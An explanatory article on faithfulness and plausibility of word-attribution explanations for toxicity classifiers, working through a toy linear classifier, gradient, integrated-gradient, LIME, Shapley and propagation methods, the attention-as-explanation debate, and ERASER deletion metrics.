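# Faithfulness and plausibility of attribution explanations for text classifiers

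## What does it mean for an explanation of a text classifier to be faithful, and what to be plausible?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. News sites and social platforms use classifiers to find abusive comments, because people post far more than any staff can read. Researchers have relied most on Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). It will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

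One way to explain why a classifier flagged a comment is to score each word for its part in the decision and show the high-scoring words as coloured highlights. Such an explanation is faithful if the highlights match what the classifier relied on, and plausible if they strike a reader as a sensible reason for the decision. An explanation can have either property without the other, and in the moderation of hateful and toxic posts, this difference affects the people who get moderated.

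### From a comment to a decision

A classifier cuts the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score *s* from the tokens, which can be any number, and the logistic function *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) converts that score into a probability between 0 and 1. The platform chooses a threshold for this probability. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* explains that the default was 0.8 in Talk, a commenting system for news sites. If a comment's probability was above 0.8, the commenter got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version was also above 0.8, it went to a moderator, who saw the probability. Research papers have often used 0.7 instead, and Hartmann and colleagues describe such choices as ad hoc and often unreported.

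It is less clear what the probability measures. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion, according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. Its documentation, as quoted in a user's question on GitHub, treats the number as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, so 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 people in 10 would. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section, and in their view the number matches neither the severity of a comment nor the agreement among annotators.

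A very small classifier can serve as an example. It starts every comment at a score of −2 (the intercept), adds 3 if the comment contains "gay", adds 4 if it contains "idiot", and ignores all other words. It is linear, meaning that it only adds up weights.

| Comment | Score | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| I am a teacher | −2 | 0.12 |
| I am a gay teacher | 1 | 0.73 |
| My neighbour is an idiot | 2 | 0.88 |
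| My gay neighbour is an idiot | 5 | 0.993 |

No platform would deploy this classifier, but we can see exactly how it works, so we can check whether any explanation of it is true. Researchers use linear classifiers for much the same purpose. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses them as a transparent reference to identify which words support a label and which count against it.

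### What an attribution is

An attribution gives each token a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. In the notation of *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), a comment *x* consists of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the classifier gives class *c* the probability *f*_c(*x*), and the explanation gives each token *t*ᵢ a number *a*ᵢ for that class. Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of weights, none of which belongs to a single word the way 3 belongs to "gay" here. Their attributions therefore usually come from a post hoc explanation, a computation run after training that leaves the classifier unchanged.

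For the toy classifier, the attributions are the weights of the words present, but a word's effect can be measured on either the score or the probability. Deleting "gay" from the teacher comment lowers the score by 3 and the probability by 0.61. Deleting it from the comment about the gay neighbour also lowers the score by 3, but lowers the probability by only 0.11, because "idiot" already brings the probability close to 1. Both scales are valid, and anyone comparing attributions across comments needs to know which one is being used.

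### Two ways for a highlight to be good

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard statement of the distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about how NLP researchers evaluate explanations. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people.

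For the comment "I am a gay teacher", an explanation that highlights "gay" is faithful, because that word alone raised the score from −2 to 1. It is not plausible, because most readers would rightly see that the word is no reason to call the comment toxic. If only "idiot" is highlighted in "My gay neighbour is an idiot", readers will find the explanation plausible because that word is the insult. But the explanation is not fully faithful, because it omits "gay", which contributed 3 of the 7 points that the words added.

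Before calling an explanation faithful, one has to say what it explains, and in most of the research that is the probability or the score. Highlighting only "idiot" correctly explains the decision at a threshold of 0.8, because the comment would still have gone to a moderator without "gay" (0.88) but would have passed without "idiot" (0.73). The same highlight does not correctly explain the score of 5, and it stops explaining the decision once the platform moves the threshold. At 0.7, either word alone would have been enough to send the comment to a moderator. At 0.9, the comment is sent to a moderator if it includes "gay" but passes if that word is removed.

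*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* calls it dangerous to confuse faithfulness with plausibility. In its example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the program's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to look further. The paper also argues that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of how good an explanation is. People who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who don't understand it can only report whether the explanation appeals to them. An annotator asked to mark the toxic words in the teacher comment, for instance, would mark none, so the one correct explanation of the classifier's output would be scored as a complete failure.

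Researchers often measure plausibility by how much an explanation overlaps with the words that annotators marked. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of faithfulness. *ICE* (2026) measured both on the same language models and found a correlation near zero between the two.

### Why "gay" has a weight at all

Training sets the weights in a classifier like this one, including the 3, so that the scores fit a large number of comments that people have already labelled. Researchers often use two collections of such comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes Civil Comments, which holds 1.8 million comments from a commenting platform for news sites. All of them have toxicity ratings from crowd workers, and 450,000 also have labels for the social groups they mention.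 The Jigsaw data come from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. One release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, has over 100,000 comments, and several annotators judged whether each was toxic or healthy. The names are easy to confuse because Jigsaw also ran a public competition on the Civil Comments data in 2019, and in some papers, including that of Wang and colleagues, "Jigsaw" refers to the competition data.

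"Gay" is an identity term, a word that names a social group and is not itself abusive. It can also be a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the data but is not a reason for it. In Civil Comments, raters found 8% of all comments toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention homosexuality, so a classifier that raises its score at the word "gay" will fit the labels somewhat better than one that does not. A spurious cue is a shortcut when a trained classifier relies on it. If training had left the weight of "gay" at 0, the word would still correlate with toxicity in the comments, but it would not be a shortcut.

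Real classifiers have behaved like the toy one. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early evaluations, Perspective API rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because they named an identity.

### A bad classifier, a bad explanation, a bad reading

Three things can go wrong between a classifier and the person looking at a highlight, and they call for different repairs.

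A faithful explanation can look absurd when the classifier is bad. The classifier scores "I am a gay teacher" at 0.73, and a highlight on "gay" correctly shows that it relies on that word. Switching to an explanation method with more sensible-looking output would only hide the problem. The classifier's weight on "gay", or the data behind that weight, needs fixing.

The explanation may fail to show the classifier's shortcut, as when only "idiot" is highlighted in "My gay neighbour is an idiot". The classifier has the same shortcut as before, but the label happens to be defensible here, so a reader who sees the label and the highlighting has no reason to look for the shortcut.

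A reader may also draw the wrong conclusion from a good explanation. Suppose the highlight on the neighbour comment is complete, with "gay" at 3 and "idiot" at 4. The classifier has not recognised a homophobic insult, although a moderator could easily read the highlight that way. The classifier gives the same score, 0.993, to "My gay neighbour called me an idiot", which contains the same two words but in which the writer is the one insulted. Attributions list how much each word contributes, not what the words mean together, so the moderator has inferred the homophobia from ordinary knowledge of how people talk. A cruder misreading is to see "gay" highlighted in the teacher comment and infer that the word must be a slur there.

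### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

A perfectly faithful attribution exists for the toy classifier, but generally not for a classifier that takes account of how words combine. If the toy classifier also subtracted 4 whenever "not" and "idiot" both occur, "My gay neighbour is not an idiot" would score −2 + 3 + 4 − 4 = 1. Deleting "idiot" would leave the score at 1, which suggests that the word contributed nothing. Dividing the −4 equally between the two words that trigger it would instead give "idiot" a contribution of 2 and "not" a contribution of −2. Both answers are defensible, but both lose information, because a single number per word cannot represent a rule about a pair of words.

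Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and must differ from that reasoning on some inputs. Anyone who wants to show that a method is "not faithful" will therefore eventually find a counterexample, and they thought the field was spending its effort on a long series of such refutations. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, either for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. More recent work has taken up this graded view, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts it explicitly.

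The argument against a yes-or-no verdict seems right, but degrees need a scale, and Jacovi and Goldberg left its construction to others. They did identify three assumptions behind existing tests, none of which always holds. The first is that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. If "gay" and "pride" always occur together in the test comments, a classifier that assigns 3 to "gay" and one that assigns 3 to "pride" will agree on every comment, even though they should get different explanations. The second is that similar inputs with similar outcomes should have similar explanations. The two neighbour comments in the table differ by one word and both clear a threshold of 0.8, but an explanation that treated them alike would be wrong about one of them. The third, made by tests that delete words, is that each word contributes independently of the others, which the earlier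 example "not an idiot" contradicts.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions on the input and a stated tolerance. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict, to within the tolerance, how those interventions change the output. Suppose the intervention is deleting "gay" from the neighbour comment. The full attribution predicts that the score will fall by 3, and it does. The highlight with "idiot" alone implies no change, so it is off by 3 and fails under any tolerance smaller than that. The definition also requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs, a condition that an ordinary classifier may well not meet when a word is missing from a sentence. There is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness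 an open validation problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the indirect measures rest on different assumptions.

### Who needs what

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on who is using it. A developer can retrain the classifier, and plausibility is almost useless for that. The developer wants to find the 3 on "gay", which means looking at attributions for many comments, including those the classifier got right, because a shortcut that produces correct labels can go unnoticed for a long time.

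An outside auditor can detect the bias without any attribution by submitting "I am a straight teacher" and "I am a gay teacher" and comparing the scores, 0.12 and 0.73. A faithful attribution would also show which words are responsible for such differences in comments that were not written as tests. It would not show how the classifier came to give those words their weight. Hartmann and colleagues found that outsiders could measure the disparities in Perspective API but not explain them, because Jigsaw had not documented who the annotators were or what instructions they had followed, and an attribution cannot supply that information.

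Conversation AI, the project page for Perspective API, advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors. It suggested, among other things, using them to help human moderators choose what to review. A moderator with little time to judge a comment needs to know whether the model flagged it for something the rules forbid, and a plausible but unfaithful highlight does the most harm here, as with the judge. Better decisions by moderators would not prove the highlights faithful either. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* imagines a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Although every highlight would be unfaithful, users would do better with them than without, because they would learn to distrust the model when it highlighted punctuation.

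Someone whose post is removed needs a reason they can check against the platform's rules and contest. For the teacher, a faithful highlight on "gay" is strong evidence for an appeal. If the platform invites a rewrite, the highlight also accurately shows the teacher how to get the comment published, which is to stop mentioning being gay. The plausible explanation is less useful to the man who wrote the neighbour comment. Seeing only "idiot" highlighted, he changes it to "bore", and the probability drops to 0.73. If the platform's threshold is 0.7, the comment stays blocked, and the highlight doesn't show him why.

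## How do attribution methods score each word?

Unlike the toy classifier, a neural classifier has no separate weight for each word. It turns each token *t*ᵢ into an embedding *x*ᵢ, which is a list of numbers, and passes all the embeddings through many layers to compute its output. In the standard version of BERT, a language model that many toxicity classifiers build on, each embedding has 768 numbers. Below, *F* is the output being explained, either the score or the probability.

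Most attribution methods change the input and record what happens to *F*. They differ in what they change, by how much, and what they compare the result with, and these differences can greatly affect the scores. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four methods applied to the same BERT classifier and the same sentence from a film review. One method gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on people's names could not have used these results to confirm it or rule it out.

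### Gradients

The gradient ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as the embedding of token *i* changes slightly. One forward pass computes the prediction and one backward pass computes the gradients for all tokens, so this family of methods needs the least computation.

The gradient for one token is a list of numbers as long as the embedding, but a highlight needs a single number. Researchers have used the mean of the list, its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) and its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). If embeddings had only two numbers, and the gradient was (3, −3) for "idiot" and (1, 1) for "my", the means would be 0 and 1, so "my" would rank higher. The L2 norms would be 4.2 and 1.4, so "idiot" would rank higher. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the embedding moves. The mean corresponds to moving the embedding in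 one particular direction, in which all the numbers rise equally, and that direction has no special significance in language.

Gradient times input multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products:

*a*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ

If the embedding of "idiot" is (1, −0.5), the attribution is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. This estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant along the way. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier because its gradient is constant.

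In a neural network, the gradient usually changes as the input changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so both gradient methods give the input a score of 0, even though the output would fall to 0 if *x* were 0. The same problem, called saturation, can occur when a classifier is already very confident about a comment.

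### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed averaging the gradient over a whole route instead of taking it at the end point. The route is a straight line from a baseline input *x*′, which stands for absent information, to the actual input *x*:

*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points along the line, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the token's embedding minus the baseline. For the flat function above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the function's full rise.

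The result equals the full rise because integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). At every point along the line, the output's rate of change is the sum of the contributions from the individual tokens. Adding up the rate of change over the whole line gives the total change, and adding up each token's part gives that token's attribution.

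*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution, so a word with a score of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 of the change in output. Completeness does not determine how to divide that change among the words. In the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) show that every smooth path from baseline to input gives the same total, but each word's share depends on the path. A method that credited the entire change to the first word of every comment would also be complete, so completeness shows only that the scores add up to the total change and is not evidence of faithfulness.

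Each point requires one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Because of completeness, a sum far from the correct total means the program needs more points.

The choice of baseline is harder to check. For text, people have used zero vectors, the average embedding, or the embedding of a special token that stands for a masked word, an unknown word or padding. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zero vectors. They concede that these are not a valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural way to represent a word with no importance. The points between the baseline and the comment are not valid texts either. They are out-of-distribution inputs, unlike anything in the training data, so training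 does not constrain how the classifier behaves on them.

### Removing words

Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, needs no gradients. It removes one token, runs the classifier again and takes the difference:

*a*ᵢ = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* without token *i*)

A comment of *n* tokens takes *n* + 1 forward passes. The method uses only the model's outputs, so an outsider can apply it to a service such as Perspective API. The user has to choose between deleting each token and replacing it with a mask or unknown-word token, and either choice can leave an odd sentence.

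LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many words at a time. It makes a large number of copies of the comment, each with a random subset of the words missing, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, and uses that model's weights as attributions. With *z*ᵢ = 1 if a copy keeps word *i* and 0 if not, the fit minimises

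Σ *π*(*z*) · (*F*(copy *z*) − *w*₀ − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ)²

where *π*(*z*) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each copy costs a forward pass. Bastings and colleagues tried 100, 1,000 and 3,000 copies, with masked, unknown and erased words. The user also has to choose how quickly *π* falls off with distance, and since the copies are random, two runs can give somewhat different scores. The weights need not add up to the classifier's output, a weakness that Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, count among the reasons why researchers turned to Shapley values.

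### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. In a text classifier the players are the words, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the words in the set *S* are present. Start with no words, add them one at a time in a random order, and note how much the output changes when word *i* arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

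*a*ᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain word *i*. Shapley proved that no other rule has all of four properties. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets nothing, and the shares in a combination of two games are the same combination of the shares in each.

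The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of words. A comment of 20 words has more than a million subsets, and Sarpong and Commey regard anything longer as generally infeasible. KernelSHAP gets round this with a regression like LIME's on a sample of subsets. For a copy that keeps *k* of the *n* words, it uses the weight

*π* = (*n* − 1) / (C(*n*, *k*) · *k* · (*n* − *k*))

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *n*. In a ten-word comment, a copy with one word left has 70 times the weight of a copy with five. For the full comment and the empty one the weight is infinite, so the fit must match the classifier exactly on those two, and this is what makes the attributions complete. With all subsets included, the regression returns the Shapley values themselves. Toolkits take other short cuts too: Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, use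 a faster variant called Partition SHAP.

A word's score depends on how the method represents the word's absence. The method can replace the word with a fixed token, or it can average the classifier's output over the words likely to appear in that position, given the rest of the comment. In "You stupid idiot", if the likely replacements for "idiot" are mostly other insults, averaging over them hardly lowers the output, and "idiot" gets little credit. The two options agree only if words occur independently of one another, which they do not in language. Two papers that both report "SHAP values" may therefore have computed different quantities.

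### Tracing the output back through the network

Propagation methods start from the output and divide it up, layer by layer, until they reach the tokens. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the output score is the initial stock of relevance. Each unit passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied. If *h*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i* and *w*ᵢⱼ the weight from *i* to *j*, the basic rule is

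*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*h*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *h*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The rule divides by the sum of the contributions, so it becomes unstable when that sum is close to zero, and variants add a small constant to prevent this. The choice of rule for each type of layer can also alter the scores. DeepLIFT, a related method, divides up the difference between the activations for the actual input and those for a baseline input. Both methods take about as much computing as a gradient.

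Sundararajan and colleagues object that these methods can give different attributions for two networks that compute exactly the same function, and they built a pair of small networks to show it. Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanation is supposed to explain. The network's internal computation is irrelevant to a moderator who wants to know how the output responds to words. But if a faithful explanation has to follow the model's actual reasoning, two networks that compute the same function in different ways might well need different explanations.

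DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses a difficulty specific to transformers such as BERT. Their layers mix tokens, so the vector at the position of "idiot" soon contains information from the whole comment. DecompX keeps each vector as a sum of parts, one for each input token, and carries the parts separately through the layers and the final classification step, where they become each token's contribution to a class. Nonlinear steps require an approximation, because applying them to each part and adding the results does not give the output for the whole vector.

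### Scale, sign and word pieces

For the toy classifier, every method that multiplies by the input, deletes words or averages over subsets gives the same attributions for the score, or logit. They disagree on the probability, even though the classifier only adds up weights. The table shows the attributions for "My gay neighbour is an idiot", with each word's presence coded as 0 or 1 and an empty comment as the baseline.

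| Method | Score: "gay", "idiot" | Probability: "gay", "idiot" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3, 4 | 0.02, 0.03 |
| Occlusion | 3, 4 | 0.11, 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 4 | 0.37, 0.50 |
| Shapley values | 3, 4 | 0.36, 0.51 |

The disagreement comes from the logistic function, which is nearly flat at a probability of 0.993. The gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the score (the logit) times *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.007 here and 0.20 for "I am a gay teacher". This factor is the same for every word in a comment, so it does not change their ranking. Integrated gradients average over points with different factors, which can change the ranking in a neural network. Bastings and colleagues found in their experiments that using logits or probabilities made a noticeable difference only for integrated gradients.

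Signed scores distinguish words that raise the output from words that lower it. A norm is never negative, so it can highlight "not" and "idiot" equally strongly in "not an idiot", even though "idiot" raises the toxicity score and "not" lowers it. Signed scores are ambiguous unless the class they refer to is stated. If a comment is classified as non-toxic, a positive score may mean that the word favours "toxic" or that it favours the predicted class, "non-toxic".

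BERT splits many rare words into pieces that each get a score, and these scores must be combined into one for the whole word. If the pieces of an insult score 0.5 and −0.3, the word gets 0.2 by adding, 0.1 by averaging and 0.5 by keeping the largest. Only adding preserves completeness, but it can favour words with many pieces. For occlusion, it makes more sense to remove the whole word at once, since a leftover piece may be a different word. Wang and colleagues faced a similar choice with comments containing several identity terms. They kept the score with the largest absolute value and found that sums and averages led to similar outcomes.

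### When either of two insults is enough

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a comment contains "idiot" or "moron" or both, and 0 otherwise. With *a* and *b* for the presence of the two words, the function is

*f*(*a*, *b*) = *a* + *b* − *ab*

and the comment "You idiot, you moron" has *a* = *b* = 1.

The gradient for *a* is 1 − *b*, which is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. Occlusion gives *f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0. By symmetry, the other insult also gets 0, so all three methods score both words as contributing nothing.

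Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero follow the line on which *a* and *b* rise together from 0 to 1. Along this line, the gradient 1 − *b* falls from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5. The Shapley value is also 0.5, because adding an insult raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second. A least-squares fit with equal weights on all four versions of the comment (both words, either word, neither) gives 0.5 too, because the output averages 1 with "idiot" present and 0.5 without it. The fit also needs a constant of 0.25, so it predicts 1.25 for the original comment instead of 1, which shows that the constant and weights in a LIME-style fit may not add up to the output.

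These calculations are all correct, but attribution methods can disagree because they measure different things. The score of zero is the change in output if the writer removes this one word, while the score of half is the word's share of the difference in output between this comment and an empty one. A writer who confuses the two might remove "moron" and wrongly expect the output to drop by half.

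A classifier might react only when two words, such as "shut" and "up", occur together. Its function is then *f*(*a*, *b*) = *ab*, which Sarpong and Commey use to make the same point about disagreement.

| Method | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
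| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Equal-weight least squares | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Occlusion gives different scores for the two classifiers, but the scores add up to less than the output for one classifier and more than the output for the other. Integrated gradients and Shapley values produce scores that add up to the right total, but they give identical scores for two opposite rules.

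The agreement among the last three rows is also fragile. When a comment has three insults and any one of them is enough, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each word 1/3, but the least-squares fit gives each 1/4. Integrated gradients can also differ from Shapley values because they depend on the classifier's output for half-present words. For example, the function 1 − (1 − *a*)²(1 − *b*) has the same output as *a* + *b* − *ab* for every comment anyone could write, so the Shapley values are still 0.5 each, but integrated gradients give 2/3 to one insult and 1/3 to the other.

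This does not make every method equally good for every purpose. If the classifier instead flagged any comment containing "idiot" or "gay", occlusion would give "gay" a score of 0 in a comment that contains both. That score correctly describes the effect of deleting the word, but it doesn't help a developer looking for shortcuts, who would find this one only in comments that contain "gay" without "idiot". Methods can also disagree for simpler reasons, such as using too few points or too few copies. And the argument covers only methods for which someone can state what the scores measure, which was unclear for years in the case of attention weights.

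### The dispute over attention weights

An attention layer gives every token a weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the network uses them to average the token vectors before it makes its prediction. Because the network already computes these weights, using them as scores takes no extra computation. Many papers displayed them as highlights, assuming that a heavily weighted word was responsible for the output.

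Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly on recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Recurrent networks read a text word by word. They compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.4 for short film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than attention did with either. In a simpler network that did not mix neighbouring words before the attention layer, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. This suggests that the correlations were lower in recurrent networks because the vector at a word's position already contains information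 about other words, so the attention weight on that position does not apply to that word alone.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained networks while leaving everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste". They found other weights that emphasized words such as "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They argued that if such different highlights go with the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

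Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), set attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers and checked how the decisions changed. Removing heavily weighted items tended to have a larger effect, but gradient-based rankings often predicted the effect better than the size of the weights. They concluded that attention is only a noisy indicator of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in their reply *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about correlations but disputed the experiment with substituted weights. Jain and Wallace had generated new weights separately for each text, by shuffling or by an automated search, and had disconnected the attention weights from the part of the network that normally computes them, so no trained model had produced the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not refute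 the first, because attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings lead to the same yes or no.

"Attention is not not Explanation" ran four tests of whether attention can serve as an explanation. In one, setting all attention weights equal barely hurt accuracy on some tasks. On news articles, the F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention contributed so little there that the dataset can't be used to test whether it explains predictions. Another test retrained the model with eight random seeds to measure how much attention varies by chance. It varied little for short film reviews but a lot for one class of hospital records.

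In another test, they gave the attention weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On long film reviews, it reached an F1 score of 0.905 with these weights, compared with 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. Finally, they trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, but the attention changed less than it had in Jain and Wallace's search, which handled each text separately. With the new weights, the simpler network did much worse than with the original weights on three of four tasks (scoring 0.700 on the long film reviews) and just as well on the fourth, which was about types of anaemia. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a later attempt to train such models for question answering and for inference between sentences, which did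 not produce different attention at all.

The dispute settled that attention is a poor substitute for gradients or deletion in these recurrent networks, since both sides accept the correlations. It also showed that attention weights are not arbitrary, because a simpler network can make good use of them. It did not settle whether this makes them an explanation. The test with the simpler network is weak evidence of faithfulness, since it shows that the weights are useful to a different model without showing how much the original model depended on them.

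The experiments are weaker evidence about current classifiers, because standard BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights each, and someone has to select or combine them. Wang and colleagues tried plain attention and two ways of following it through the layers, called rollout and flow. Attention weights also have no sign and are not tied to a class, so a high weight on "gay" in "I am a gay teacher" would not show whether the word raised or lowered the classifier's toxicity estimate. A low weight would not show that the classifier ignored the word, because developers can train a classifier to put little attention on such words while still using them.

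## Can faithfulness be measured by deleting words?

If a classifier relied on a word, deleting that word should change its output. Most automatic tests of faithfulness use this idea, because it needs no human judgement of the explanation. The form of the tests that most later papers use comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label.

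### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of the predicted class for the whole comment *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words. The two basic measures are

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

An explanation with high comprehensiveness counts as faithful, because the classifier loses confidence without the highlighted words. A low sufficiency score is better, because it means the highlighted words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

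The linear classifier gives "My gay neighbour is an idiot" a probability of 0.993. Without "idiot" the probability is 0.731, and with only "idiot" it is 0.881.

| Highlighted | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 0.262 | 0.113 |
| "gay" | 0.113 | 0.262 |
| "gay" and "idiot" | 0.874 | 0 |
| "neighbour" | 0 | 0.874 |

Both measures correctly rank "idiot" above "gay", since the weights are 4 and 3. They also rank the two-word highlight above either single word, so a method could improve its results just by highlighting more. A fair comparison needs highlights of equal length. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues set that length to the average length of the passages annotators had marked, so human highlights can influence a test that is supposed to be independent of them.

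*ERASER* also offers an average over several deletion lengths, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The program deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn and averages the falls in probability. With cut-offs of one and two words, ranking "idiot" before "gay" gives the neighbour comment an average comprehensiveness of (0.262 + 0.874)/2 = 0.568, and the reverse order gives (0.113 + 0.874)/2 = 0.493. The formula in *ERASER* also counts the fall of 0 when nothing is deleted, which would reduce the two averages to 0.379 and 0.329. In short comments, the percentages hardly differ in what they delete. If the program rounds up, the 1%, 5% and 10% cut-offs all delete the same single word from a six-word comment.

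DeYoung and colleagues included random scores as a baseline. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, LIME reached an average comprehensiveness of 0.212, gradients 0.059, attention 0.037 and random scores 0.034, so attention barely beat chance on this measure. DeYoung and colleagues still called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

### Sentences with holes

Deleting "idiot" from the neighbour comment leaves "My gay neighbour is an". The toy classifier can handle this fragment, but if a neural classifier was trained on whole comments, its training data may contain nothing like it. Many researchers have worried that the output then changes because the input is odd rather than because a word is missing.

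Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider that version of the objection too weak, because for one particular trained classifier only the words changed, so the cause is clear. Their own objection is that the output for the fragment can depend on the random starting weights and the training settings. Suppose someone trains BERT on single words from a sentiment dictionary and then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation depends on the output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in training, so that output comes largely from the starting weights and settings. People expect an importance score to reflect what the classifier learned from data, but here it would partly reflect those weights and settings.

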